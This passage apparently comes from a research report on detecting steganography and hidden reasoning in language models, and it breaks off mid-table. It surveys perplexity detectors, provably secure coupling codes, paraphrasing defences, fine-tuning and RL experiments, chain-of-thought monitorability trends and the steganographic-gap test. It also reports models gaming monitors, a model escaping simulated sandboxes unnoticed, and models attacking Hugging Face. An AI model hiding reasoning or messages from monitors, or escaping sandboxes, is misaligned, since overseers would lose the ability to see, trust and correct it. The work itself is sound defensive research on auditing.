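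### Measuring how surprising the words are

A reference model can be used to calculate how surprising each word is, in bits, as −log₂ of its probability. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average surprise. In the four-word example, hiding a message lowers the average surprise slightly, from 1.85 to 1.80 bits. The variance rises from 0.38 to 0.44 because the code uses the most likely and least likely words too often. An auditor should therefore measure variance as well as perplexity, and treat unusually low perplexity as a possible sign of a message.

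Dimgba and Williams built a detector from 17 measurements of this and related kinds. Two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, generated answers of about 64 or 256 tokens on ten topics. The researchers then used two smaller models to compute features of each answer, including the average surprise of its tokens, the variance of that surprise and the share of very unlikely tokens. They trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, to separate answers with hidden messages from clean ones, and always tested it on a topic missing from its training data.

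The researchers tried two ways of hiding a message in the wording. In the rank code, a secret key divides the eight most likely tokens into two groups, and each bit determines which group the next token comes from. The synonym code replaces a few words in a finished answer.

| | Rank code | Synonym code |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | 1 bit per token | 1 to 4 bits per answer |
| AUROC | 0.986 | 0.725 |
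| Messages flagged at a 1% false-alarm rate | 51 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

Even for the rank code, where the AUROC is close to 1, the detector misses half the messages at a strict threshold. The synonym code is probably harder to detect because it changes so few words. A classifier trained only on that code, with a slightly larger set of answers, reached an AUROC of just 0.738. The false-alarm rate is imprecise because it comes from one flagged answer among 104 clean ones. The same two models wrote the training and test answers, so the detector might do worse on text from a third model.

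*Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (Shportko, 2026) tested Binoculars, a score developed to identify machine-written text by comparing the probabilities that two models assign to it. Each sentence hid one of eight colours, or three bits. A language model rewrote the sentence to suggest the colour, for example by adding "bloodshed" for red.

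The average score of 300 texts was 1.65 with the message and 1.34 after paraphrasing. The standard deviations were 1.23 and 0.73, so the scores overlap heavily, and the score fell in only 63% of the pairs. Shportko did not compare the texts containing the message with unparaphrased texts that had no message, so part of the difference may come from the paraphrasing itself.

Shportko also presents a proof that a payload must increase a text's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the text. The proof assumes that the text's meaning determines its wording almost completely and that the payload is independent of the meaning. But the recipient can read the payload from the wording, so the two assumptions can hold together only if the payload is trivially short. The proof therefore does not guarantee that perplexity will reveal a longer message.

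Perplexity tests can also become outdated quickly. *Anchored Sliding Window* (2026) compares methods designed to hide messages that survive edits to the text. Ordinary text there had an average perplexity of 15.1. Text from an earlier method, WinStega, differed from that average by 31.5, which is easy to notice, but text from the new method differed by only 0.2. Even a large shift may not indicate a hidden message, because harmless fine-tuning also changes perplexity, as Westphal and colleagues showed.

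### Training a classifier or asking a language model

Neural classifiers can learn their own features, as SRNet does for images, but they need many examples. *TI-StegoAlign* (2026) trained a separate set of detectors on 10,000 pairs of cover and stego texts for each combination of hiding method and text type. Half the texts in every test set were stego texts.

A more serious weakness of the usual test is that a classifier can succeed just by recognising machine-written text. Yan and colleagues reviewed 60 neural detectors, most of them evaluated on film reviews, tweets or news. Researchers generally use sentences from these collections as covers and give the beginnings of the sentences to a language model, which writes the stego texts. As with generated images, the covers should come from the same model as the stego texts.

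Cover-source mismatch also affects text detectors when the topic or the generating model changes. Yan and colleagues' survey lists several methods meant to reduce it, including some that adapt the detector to a new kind of text using only a few examples. The standard text collections in the survey are old, so good results on them may not carry over to current chatbots.

Asking a language model whether a text looks suspicious requires no training, although each check takes more computation than counting words. In one experiment that the survey describes, researchers gave ChatGPT up to 32 labelled examples and asked it to classify a new sentence. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that this approach can miss a message hidden in text that looks entirely normal, and can flag strange wording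 that is a harmless by-product of training. They consider it unclear whether the odd words in o3's chains of thought carry hidden information or are such a by-product.

The result also depends on which model reads the text. Tailor and colleagues gave three models the 158 answers with bits hidden in their word lengths, along with the instruction the writer had received. Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 one. Gemini had written 153 of the answers itself, which may have helped. On a mixed set of 72 answers, Claude recovered only five messages at first but 57 once the researchers explained how to extract the bits, so a model that finds no message may have missed one because it lacked the extraction method.

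A model can also recover the wrong message. The researchers edited 58 answers to change one letter of the hidden message, and Gemini still returned the original message in 44 cases. In one answer, the edit changed "me" to "ne", but Gemini returned "me". It may have produced a likely word instead of decoding every letter. An auditor should therefore confirm a model's decoding with a program that applies the suspected rule exactly.

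### Text that no statistic can expose

A sender can avoid changing the word frequencies at all. In the four-word example, let "mild" and "grey" stand for 0, and "cold" and "wet" for 1. Each pair has a total probability of 50%. To send 0, the program chooses "mild" 80% of the time and "grey" 20% of the time. To send 1, it chooses "cold" 60% of the time and "wet" 40% of the time. Since 0 and 1 are equally common in an encrypted message, the words appear exactly as often as they would without one:

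| Message bit | mild | cold | wet | grey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| Total | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 100% |

A table like this is called a coupling. Its row totals match the probabilities of the message bits, and its column totals match the model's probabilities. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) proved in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it works by a coupling. The column totals are the frequencies that an auditor sees. Since they equal the model's probabilities, the relative entropy between the two is zero and no detector can do better than guessing.

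This reduces the payload, since the word carries one bit instead of 1.75. Probabilities also rarely divide into two exact halves, so one word may have to stand sometimes for 0 and sometimes for 1, which leaves the recipient unsure. The researchers' method, iMEC, handles this by updating the probability of each possible message after every token. The sender keeps writing until almost no uncertainty about the message remains.

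In tests with GPT-2, iMEC got fewer than one bit in a million wrong. Its relative entropy was no larger than the computer's rounding error, while that of three earlier schemes was many orders of magnitude larger. The most efficient version took about ten times as long as running the model. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) describes this computing time as an obstacle to using iMEC with a full vocabulary.

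*Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) describes another perfectly secure method, in which sender and recipient generate the same random number from their shared key. Each possible next word occupies a section of a line from 0 to 1, and the section's length is the word's probability. The sender picks the word at the random number to send a 0, or the word half a line further on, wrapping around at the end, to send a 1. If both points fall on the same word, it carries no bit. This happens 80% of the time when one word has a probability of 90%, so predictable text can hide few bits.

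The guarantee of perfect security depends on several assumptions:

- The sender knows the exact distribution of ordinary texts, including the effect of the prompt and the sampling settings.
- Sender and recipient share a secret key that makes the message bits look random, and they don't reuse it in a way that links one message to another.
- The text reaches the recipient unchanged.

The recipient may fail to read the message even if the auditor does nothing. Yan and colleagues point out that hosted models can give different probabilities for the same prompt. The recipient's program may also divide the text into different tokens than the sender's did. For example, the sender may have produced "un" and "happy" as separate tokens, while the recipient's program reads "unhappy" as one. Some remedies for this mismatch alter the model's probabilities, which gives up perfect security. SyncPool preserves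 the probabilities, but its capacity drops to zero if it must use the entire vocabulary.

Careless use can also reveal the sender. Experimental programs usually stop generating text as soon as the message is complete, which can leave the text obviously unfinished. If a chatbot normally samples from all tokens and the sender uses only the 40 most likely, the absence of rarer tokens is a clue. Detection also depends on the choice of cover texts, the ordinary texts used for comparison, because text that perfectly matches a model's output may still differ from human writing. *A Plug-and-Play Method for Improving Imperceptibility and Capacity* (2024) therefore compares its stego texts with human text from the same domain.

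An auditor may also find evidence outside the text. In its announcement of iMEC, the University of Oxford warned that someone could discover a steganography app on the user's phone. On a company's servers, the equivalent would be a program that replaces the model's normal sampling.

### Rewriting the text instead of detecting the message

An active warden can paraphrase a text without knowing whether it contains a message. This disrupts perfectly secure schemes too, because their guarantee covers detection and not delivery. Dimgba and Williams used a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to rewrite answers while keeping their meaning. They compared rewriting every answer with rewriting only those that their detector had flagged:

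| Answers rewritten | Rank messages stopped | Synonym messages stopped | Clean answers rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 104 of 104 | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Those flagged at a sensitive threshold | 104 of 104 | 72 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| Those flagged at a strict threshold | 51 of 104 | 1 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

A message counted as stopped if the recipient could not recover all of it. Rewriting worked almost every time, so nearly all the failures in the lower rows come from the detector. To stop the synonym messages reliably, the auditor has to rewrite every answer, including those with no message.

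Messages carried by meaning survive paraphrasing better. In Shportko's test, a model correctly decoded 95.7% of the colours before paraphrasing and 54.8% after, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. Shportko estimates that the paraphrased text could still carry about 14 bits per kilobyte, down from 39. A sender could make up for some of the loss by repeating the message.

Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, hid messages in the way a chain of thought approaches a problem. In one version, a step that mentions how the approach could fail means 1, and a step that doesn't means 0. Each chain carried about four to six bits. The messages survived ordinary paraphrasing more often than keyword-based ones did, for all four models and both sets of problems tested. The largest difference in the share of messages recovered intact was 36 percentage points.

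When a paraphraser was told which behaviour to remove, that share fell by another 58 to 72 points. This defence requires the auditor to know or guess what carries the message. Zhou and May did not test whether a detector could tell the altered reasoning from ordinary reasoning.

Senders and recipients can also adapt to paraphrasing. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), frontier agents learned to pass hidden messages in public updates. Paraphrasing the final updates cut message recovery from 98.8% to 45%. Some paraphrases changed facts, but even among 28 that preserved them, correct answers fell from 28 to 12. In three new games with paraphrasing from the first exchange, the agents learned to communicate through the paraphrased text. By round 60, they recovered 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% of the messages, compared with 100% in matching games without paraphrasing.

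## How well current models can reason in hidden form

If hidden reasoning is rare, most of even an accurate detector's alarms will be false, so an auditor needs some idea of how likely a model is to be capable of hidden reasoning. In experiments since 2023, models have rarely managed to reason inside ordinary-looking text. However, the newest models can solve harder problems without written reasoning than earlier ones could, which leaves nothing in the text to detect.

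### Early demonstrations

In the first experiments, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt (2023) fine-tuned a model to reason with a supplied codebook and tested paraphrasing as a defence. Mathew and colleagues (2024) showed that models can develop steganographic messaging without a supplied code during reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

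*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) describes encoded reasoning that emerged in a similar way. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, with the reward

r = r_task − p_CoT,

where r_task depends on whether the answer is correct and p_CoT is a penalty for using banned words in the chain of thought. In one task, the model had to track a coin through a series of flips without writing "Heads" or "Tails". In successful runs it wrote "R" and "L" instead. In another task, multiplication, the researchers banned the asterisk and the model switched to "times". When they had banned about 70 alternatives, it used a rare Unicode variant of the asterisk.

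The researchers tested whether the model relied on its letters by beginning its reasoning with "Flip 1: R", regardless of how the coin had landed. Accuracy fell from 98% to 56%. A model that relies on the letters should be right about half the time, because the inserted letter is correct for about half the prompts and reverses the final answer for the rest. Inserting only "Flip 1:" left accuracy at 98%.

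The code only had to get past a list of banned words, and a person reading "R" and "L" would soon guess it. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, which describes some of the same experiments, reports that the model often failed to discover even a code this simple, or found a loophole in the monitor instead.

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al., 2025) tested leading models without training them. Under normal conditions, the models could not hide even short messages from a monitor, but they succeeded when they could use an unmonitored scratchpad and agree on a code. At best, they could reason in hidden form well enough to track a single bit through a few updates. *NEST* (2026) tested 34 models and found only the simplest forms of hidden reasoning, such as spelling out a count with the first letters of words or lines, though newer models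 did better.

### Three behaviours under the same conditions

Schulz and colleagues compared steganographic messaging, encoded reasoning and steganographic reasoning. They switched off the model's chain of thought and had the model hide its work in its visible answer, so that poor control over the chain of thought could not explain a failure. The model answered an ordinary question while solving a hidden task step by step. It recorded each intermediate result in the answer's formatting, for example with bold type or extra spaces. A monitor, GPT-5-mini, rated how suspicious the answer looked on a scale from 1 to 10.

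For messaging, the prompt supplied the values to hide. For encoded reasoning, the model wrote only odd words, with no ordinary question to answer.

The hidden tasks were versions of two puzzles. One was keeping a running total, which included the on-off switch described earlier. A language model can add up the total in parallel across the prompt, so a correct answer does not prove that it used its notes. The other was a shell game in which a ball starts under one of five cups and a series of moves rearranges them. According to a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a model with a fixed number of layers can track the ball internally for only a limited number of moves, and in longer games it has to write down where the ball is.

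With prompting alone, some models could hide a message they were given, but they could not reason steganographically. The researchers gave eight leading models a description of the code and two worked examples. Several combinations of model and code hid a supplied message accurately without arousing suspicion, but essentially none did so when the model had to compute the values itself. In the shell game, no model was more accurate with steganographic reasoning than with no written reasoning. GPT-5.5 could hide a message given only the description and needed a few examples for encoded reasoning, but it could not reason steganographically with any number of examples.

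Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mid-sized model, learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about 100 training steps. For steganographic reasoning, it had to track a switch through five instructions while answering short reasoning questions. After 760 steps, it encoded only 69% of the switch's values correctly, when guessing would give 50%. It got the first value right but was close to chance from the third onwards. Its score is about what a model would average by encoding two values correctly and guessing the other three (70%).

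In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on finished examples of the behaviour, so it doesn't have to discover a method by trial and error. The table shows how many steps six models needed to encode 95% of the values correctly. Percentages in brackets are the final accuracy of runs that never reached 95%.

| Model | Running total, messaging | Running total, steganographic reasoning | Shell game, messaging | Shell game, steganographic reasoning |
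|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | over 1,400 (40%) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | over 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | over 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | over 19,000 (50%) |
| Inkling | 1,000 | over 2,000 (36%) | not tested | not tested |

Encoded reasoning took at most 200 steps in every case. Steganographic reasoning succeeded in six of the eleven combinations and took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging. Lightning-30B's failure is more informative than the others because it had about ten times its messaging budget, while the researchers stopped Inkling, and Qwen on the shell game, after only twice theirs. Guessing would give 33% for the running total and 20% for the shell game, so Inkling had learned almost nothing by then.

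Schulz and colleagues suspect that hidden reasoning is hard because each token requires so much work. In one pass through its layers, the model must decode the previous value, update it, encode the new one and continue a sensible answer. Messaging doesn't require decoding or updating, and encoded reasoning doesn't require a sensible answer. The experiments don't test this explanation directly, but it fits the order in which the models learned the three behaviours.

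### The knapsack exception

Models did much better when the visible task was the knapsack puzzle described earlier, where the items chosen for each trial packing can record a hidden value. Any packing is a legitimate attempt, so the model only has to work on the hidden task when choosing them.

Of nine models, only GPT-5.5 learned to reason in hidden form from the prompt. It tracked a switch through 24 instructions and got the final state right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it answered without written reasoning. With reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from guessing to 100% encoding accuracy in about 20 training steps on a version with nine instructions.

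That training rewarded every correctly encoded value, which is more help than a model would normally get. When the researchers rewarded only the final answer, the mid-sized model learned nothing in the same number of steps. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, reached 100% by step 30 and began recording the intermediate states, although nothing rewarded it for doing so. The prompt had described the code, so the model learned to use it but did not invent it.

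An auditor should therefore expect steganographic reasoning to appear first in text that involves many arbitrary choices. Schulz and colleagues give the example of variable names in code written by coding agents. A program with 24 variable names could store 24 bits if the agent chose each name from two equally natural options, such as "total" and "sum".

The results could also underestimate what the best models can do. Schulz and colleagues tested frontier models only by prompting, in July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. They used their stronger methods, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, only on models below the frontier. But they told the models what to do and chose hidden tasks far simpler than planning a serious crime, so success does not mean a model would hide its reasoning in ordinary use.

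### Did the model use what it had hidden?

A model could work out the hidden values internally and then write them down, which would be hidden messaging rather than hidden reasoning. Three checks help rule this out.

The first is accuracy by position. A model that works internally tends to get the first few values right and then make errors, as Qwen did at the third value. GPT-5.5 was still encoding every value correctly at the 24th position of the knapsack task.

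The second comparison is with the same model's accuracy when it answers immediately. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 46% to 92%, which shows that producing the text helped it. But a longer answer also gives a model more passes through its layers, which it could use for internal calculation regardless of the words it writes. Skaf and colleagues call this internalised reasoning. The steganographic gap, which Anwar and colleagues propose, instead compares an agent that can decode a text with one that cannot.

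The third check deals with this possibility by corrupting one value in the text and letting the model continue. Here is how it works for a switch that starts at 0, with the fourth value changed from 1 to 0:

| Instruction | flip | keep | flip | flip | keep | flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct states | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Continuation if the model ignores its text | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (changed) | 1 | 0 |
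| Continuation if the model reads its text | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (changed) | 0 | 1 |

When Schulz and colleagues changed a value beyond the first three or four positions, none of the successfully trained models returned to the correct states. The knapsack models, Qwen and Inkling-Small carried the error forward, as in the last row. Nemotron-3-Super and gpt-oss-120B produced values that matched neither the correct states nor those that would follow from the error. This suggests that they also depended on the text, but the evidence is weaker because an unexpected value might have confused them.

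Some models did recover from changes to the first few values, so they could evidently work out those values internally. The check also creates a situation that never arose in training, and it shows only whether a model follows the text or its internal calculation when the two disagree. Schulz and colleagues call the evidence "good, but not conclusive".

### Learning speed as a possible test

All these experiments teach a model to hide its reasoning, but an auditor wants to know whether a given model already can. *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (Shiromani and colleagues, December 2026) addresses this problem through transfer learning, in which training on one task makes another easier to learn. A model that already reasons steganographically might therefore need unusually little training to do so with a new code.

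Such a test would need a baseline, since a capable model may learn everything quickly. One option is to divide the number of steps a model takes to learn steganographic reasoning by the number it takes to learn messaging. But this ratio ranged from 2.4 to 20 in models that had shown no sign of the ability beforehand, so a low ratio would not be strong evidence by itself. A copy of the same model from earlier in its training would be a better comparison.

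### Harder problems with less written reasoning

A model that can solve a problem without writing anything down does not need to hide its reasoning in coded text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability with mathematics problems that a model must answer without written working. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. AISI had earlier estimated about 30 minutes for Astra, and warned that this figure might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

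Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their chains of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated poor control as a safeguard, but this safeguard was much weaker by the time Astra was released. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, according to Astra's system card (OpenAI's safety report on the model), as quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*. In AISI's tests, recent models still struggled to leave out specified content when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.

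OpenAI found no sign that Astra can reason steganographically. Astra could solve a hidden mathematics problem alongside its main task, but a monitor with access to both Astra's reasoning and actions always detected it. The monitor had been instructed to look for irrelevant mathematics, which made detection easier. OpenAI concludes that a model like Astra can probably evade monitoring only on tasks it can complete without a chain of thought.

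*astra is hard to monitor* disputes this conclusion. A model could write down harmless facts that help with a forbidden task and leave the incriminating part of the plan unwritten. For example, an agent planning to copy files without permission could openly list the available disks as part of its normal work, then decide internally which one to use. The text would contain no encoded message, and every sentence would be true and relevant to the official task.

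Watching a model's actions only partly makes up for not seeing its reasoning. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

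*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on AISI's tests, concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Why the trend may continue

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models that predict text better after initial training (those with lower perplexity) can do more without written reasoning. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers consider both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models improve.

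draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. If it holds, developers don't have to train a model to conceal anything for its visible reasoning to become less informative. Ordinary progress is enough.

As Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, a model can do only so much in a single step of computation, and it writes down intermediate results to get further. Recurrent depth is an architectural change that lets a model do more computation before it writes, by sending activations through some of the same layers repeatedly. For example, if a model runs 20 of its 60 layers four times, each token passes through 40 + 4 × 20 = 120 layers' worth of computation without adding any weights.

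In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* drew attention to OpenAI's use of recurrent depth in Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that OpenAI used the technique for only part of the model. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki also expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

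Several safety researchers told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might use the technique more heavily. Investigators have relied on written reasoning before. When OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to establish what had happened.

It is unclear how much recurrent depth contributed to Astra's results. OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability to greater capability, while *astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large for capability alone to explain. In either case, more of the reasoning takes place between one token and the next, which matters more to an auditor than the cause.

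### From text to activations

The absence of the necessary reasoning from a model's chain of thought is evidence that it isn't using an ability only if the problem is too hard for it to solve internally, without writing out its reasoning. In mathematics, the longest problems a model could solve internally went from those that take a student about 6 minutes to those that take about 40. An empty chain of thought from Astra is therefore not evidence that it hasn't solved a 20-minute problem, although it would have been for earlier models.

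The intermediate results still have to exist somewhere, so an auditor can look for them in the activations. In the shell game, the auditor could train probes on activations at successive layers to predict the ball's position after each move. If the model uses recurrent depth, the auditor would also record activations after each repetition. A probe's success would not prove that the model uses the information, so the auditor would need a counterpart to the corruption check, altering the activation until the probe predicts a different cup and then seeing whether the model's answer changes to match.

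Astra's system card lists activation monitoring among the alternatives OpenAI is investigating to reading the chain of thought. Monitoring activations is harder, because a person reading a chain of thought can notice a plan that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe detects only the property it was trained on. Outside auditors would also need access to the model's internals, which companies that offer a model only as an online service do not normally give them.

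## Testing whether written reasoning carries information its readers cannot use

An auditor who can't record a model's activations may still be able to collect its chains of thought, or traces. Image detectors are trained on both stego images and clean photographs. Comparing suspect traces with benign ones in the same way would require a set of traces with nothing hidden in them, and to assemble that set, the auditor would already need a way to tell which traces hide something.

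Anwar and colleagues argue that this circularity rules out classical steganalysis for a model's reasoning. Using reference traces from another model helps little, because ordinary reasoning varies considerably with the model and its training. Traces from an earlier version of the same model are a closer match, but any difference could be a change of style.

The wording of a trace is also a poor guide to whether it contains a code, because odd wording can be harmless and normal wording can hide one. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) also distinguishes encoded reasoning from post-hoc rationalisation, in which a model already has its answer and writes a plausible argument for it.

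Two tests don't require a set of benign traces. In the paraphrase-and-train test, researchers rewrite traces and check whether a model trained on the new versions does worse. The steganographic gap compares how much the same trace helps different readers.

### Training a model on paraphrased reasoning

Suppose a model writes a numbered list to record a 1 and a bulleted list to record a 0, and uses the bit a few lines later. Paraphrasing the text should scramble the bit but keep the argument. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (2025), Fabien Roger turned this idea into a test:

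1. Collect 10,000 traces in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved mathematics problems correctly.
2. Have another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them.
3. Take the base model, from before the training that taught it to reason at length. Train one copy on the original traces and another on the paraphrases.
4. Give both copies new problems. Each writes its own reasoning in the style it has learned, then answers.

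If the original model had relied on a code that paraphrasing destroys, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse. The two copies scored almost the same on the MATH benchmark. Roger also trained a weaker base model to answer with no reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both versions did poorly, so the content of the reasoning mattered, and the extra computing time from writing a longer text could not replace it.

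Anthropic repeated the test on a newer model and published the result in the *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (February 2026). This test used 11,000 traces, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the paraphraser and problems from AIME 2025, a difficult American mathematics competition. The two copies again performed very similarly. Because the test is expensive, Anthropic ran it on a version of Opus 4.6 from before training ended. It expects the finished model to behave the same way, since encoded reasoning would probably emerge gradually and most of the reinforcement learning was already over.

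Paraphrasing may remove only part of a code. Roger judged from reading the paraphrases that they would destroy at least 20% of a code, so the code could contribute at most five times the difference in accuracy between the two copies. The limit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about 7 percentage points, which implies an observed difference of about 1.4. Reasoning as a whole raised accuracy by more than 50 points. A difference of 5 points in a future model would be far more worrying, because a code could then account for up to 25 points.

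The 20% estimate is a judgement, not a measurement. With a sample of 1,500, chance alone can also shift the difference by one or two percentage points, and the factor of five multiplies that error.

### How each result can mislead

Equal scores may mean that there was no code, that the code survived the paraphrasing and both copies learned it, or that neither copy could learn it from the examples. A lower score after training on paraphrases may mean that a code was lost, that the paraphraser dropped steps of the argument, or that the new text was harder to imitate. When Roger deleted 20% of the words at random, accuracy fell sharply, and by about as much for paraphrased traces as for the originals.

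A paraphraser can also translate a code instead of destroying it. If it always swapped numbered lists for bulleted ones and vice versa, the bit would survive with its meaning reversed. To destroy the code, the paraphraser has to use one kind of list throughout or choose at random.

Anwar and colleagues tested the paraphrasing step on codes they had planted. They trained the model Qwen3-30B-A3B to summarise loan applications and then accept or reject each one from its summary alone. The correct decision depended entirely on whether the applicant was English or Welsh. The summaries never mentioned nationality, but the model had learned to encode it in them. The financial facts alone predict the correct decision only about 70% of the time.

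The researchers tried two sets of instructions for the paraphraser. The mild ones were adapted from Roger's, and the aggressive ones told it to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure. The table shows how often the model still made the right decision:

| How the summary encoded nationality | Original | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 100% | 61% |
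| Numbered or bulleted lists | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or sceptical memo | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser left even the list code almost untouched. Neither paraphraser changed the last two codes much, which are part of the meaning. A model trained on such paraphrases could still learn the code, and the test would show no difference.

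The aggressive paraphraser also distorted facts in about 16% of summaries. In one, it changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount. On summaries with no code, it lowered the share of correct rejections from 67% to 59%, because vague wording hid the applicants' financial problems. An auditor could mistake such a drop for evidence of a code.

These results show that paraphrasing can fail, but not that it failed for Claude. The codes were planted, the paraphraser was a different model, and a mathematical argument leaves less room for slanted wording than a loan summary. Anthropic's evidence covers only mathematics without tools and dates from February 2026, and later models may reason differently.

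### Measuring how much a trace helps each reader

Whoever hides information usually intends to use it. If a trace contains hidden hints for passing a difficult software test, an agent that can read the hints should pass more often than an equally capable agent that can't. An auditor can measure this difference even if the trace looks normal and the hints are hidden with a perfectly secure code, which no statistical detector can find.

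Anwar and colleagues build on a concept called usable information. Encrypting a text preserves the information in it, but nobody without the key can use it. Similarly, a French text is no use to someone who reads only English. Translating it creates usable information, although processing data can never increase relative entropy. The amount therefore depends on the reader and on what the reader is trying to do:

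I = U(question and trace) − U(question alone).

Here U is the highest average score the reader can achieve, for example the share of questions answered correctly. The receiver is the reader that may know the code. For a model's own reasoning, the receiver is the suspect model itself, reading what it wrote earlier. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. The test has five steps:

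1. Choose questions with known answers and a way to score the responses. The questions can be the problems the suspect model was solving or something else the auditor worries about, such as where it put a backdoor in a program.
2. Have the suspect model write several traces for each problem.
3. Ask the receiver and the sentinel to answer immediately, without seeing a trace.
4. Ask both again with the trace, but without letting them add reasoning of their own.
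5. Subtract each reader's score in step 3 from its score in step 4. If the trace lowered a reader's average score, count the gain as zero, because the reader could have ignored it.

The steganographic gap is the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen.

Dividing by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap:

Δ / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec.

The normalised gap, when positive, is the share of the receiver's benefit from the trace that the sentinel cannot get. It is 0 if both benefit equally and 1 if only the receiver benefits.

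### Coin flips in code words

To try out the measure, the researchers trained small models to track a coin through a series of flips. One model reasoned in plain words, another wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and a third could write either "Sun" or "East" for heads and either "Moon" or "West" for tails. Here the model with four code words is the receiver, and each row has a different sentinel:

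| Sentinel | Receiver's gain in accuracy | Sentinel's gain in accuracy | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows all four code words | 0.52 | about 0.52 | about 0 |
| Knows "Sun" and "Moon" | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Knows no code words | 0.52 | about 0.04 | 0.92 |

In the middle row, the normalised gap is 1 − 0.37/0.52, or about 0.29. The sentinel gets 71% of the benefit because it can read two of the words, and it may guess the others from context.

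The number of code words a sentinel doesn't know would not have predicted these results. When the model with two code words was the receiver and the sentinel knew neither, the gap was 0.70. Like the sentinel in the middle row, this one lacked two words, but it had no known code word to start from. The auditor therefore has to measure how well a sentinel reads the traces rather than infer it from a list of the words the sentinel knows.

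"Sun" and "Moon" stand out in a puzzle about coins, so the encoded reasoning is undisguised. The gap measures who can use a text, regardless of whether the text looks ordinary. It also doesn't distinguish reasoning from messaging, because a model that merely copied a supplied answer into its trace in encoded form would produce a gap too.

### Does the measure behave as it should?

Another experiment hid a controlled share of each trace from the sentinel. The receiver saw the original trace, while the sentinel, a copy of the same model, saw a version in which some words were in Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The researchers first had numbers written out as words so that the cipher would cover them too. These are the normalised gaps, calculated from the published gains:

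| Share of words in cipher | Coin flips | School mathematics | Harder multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
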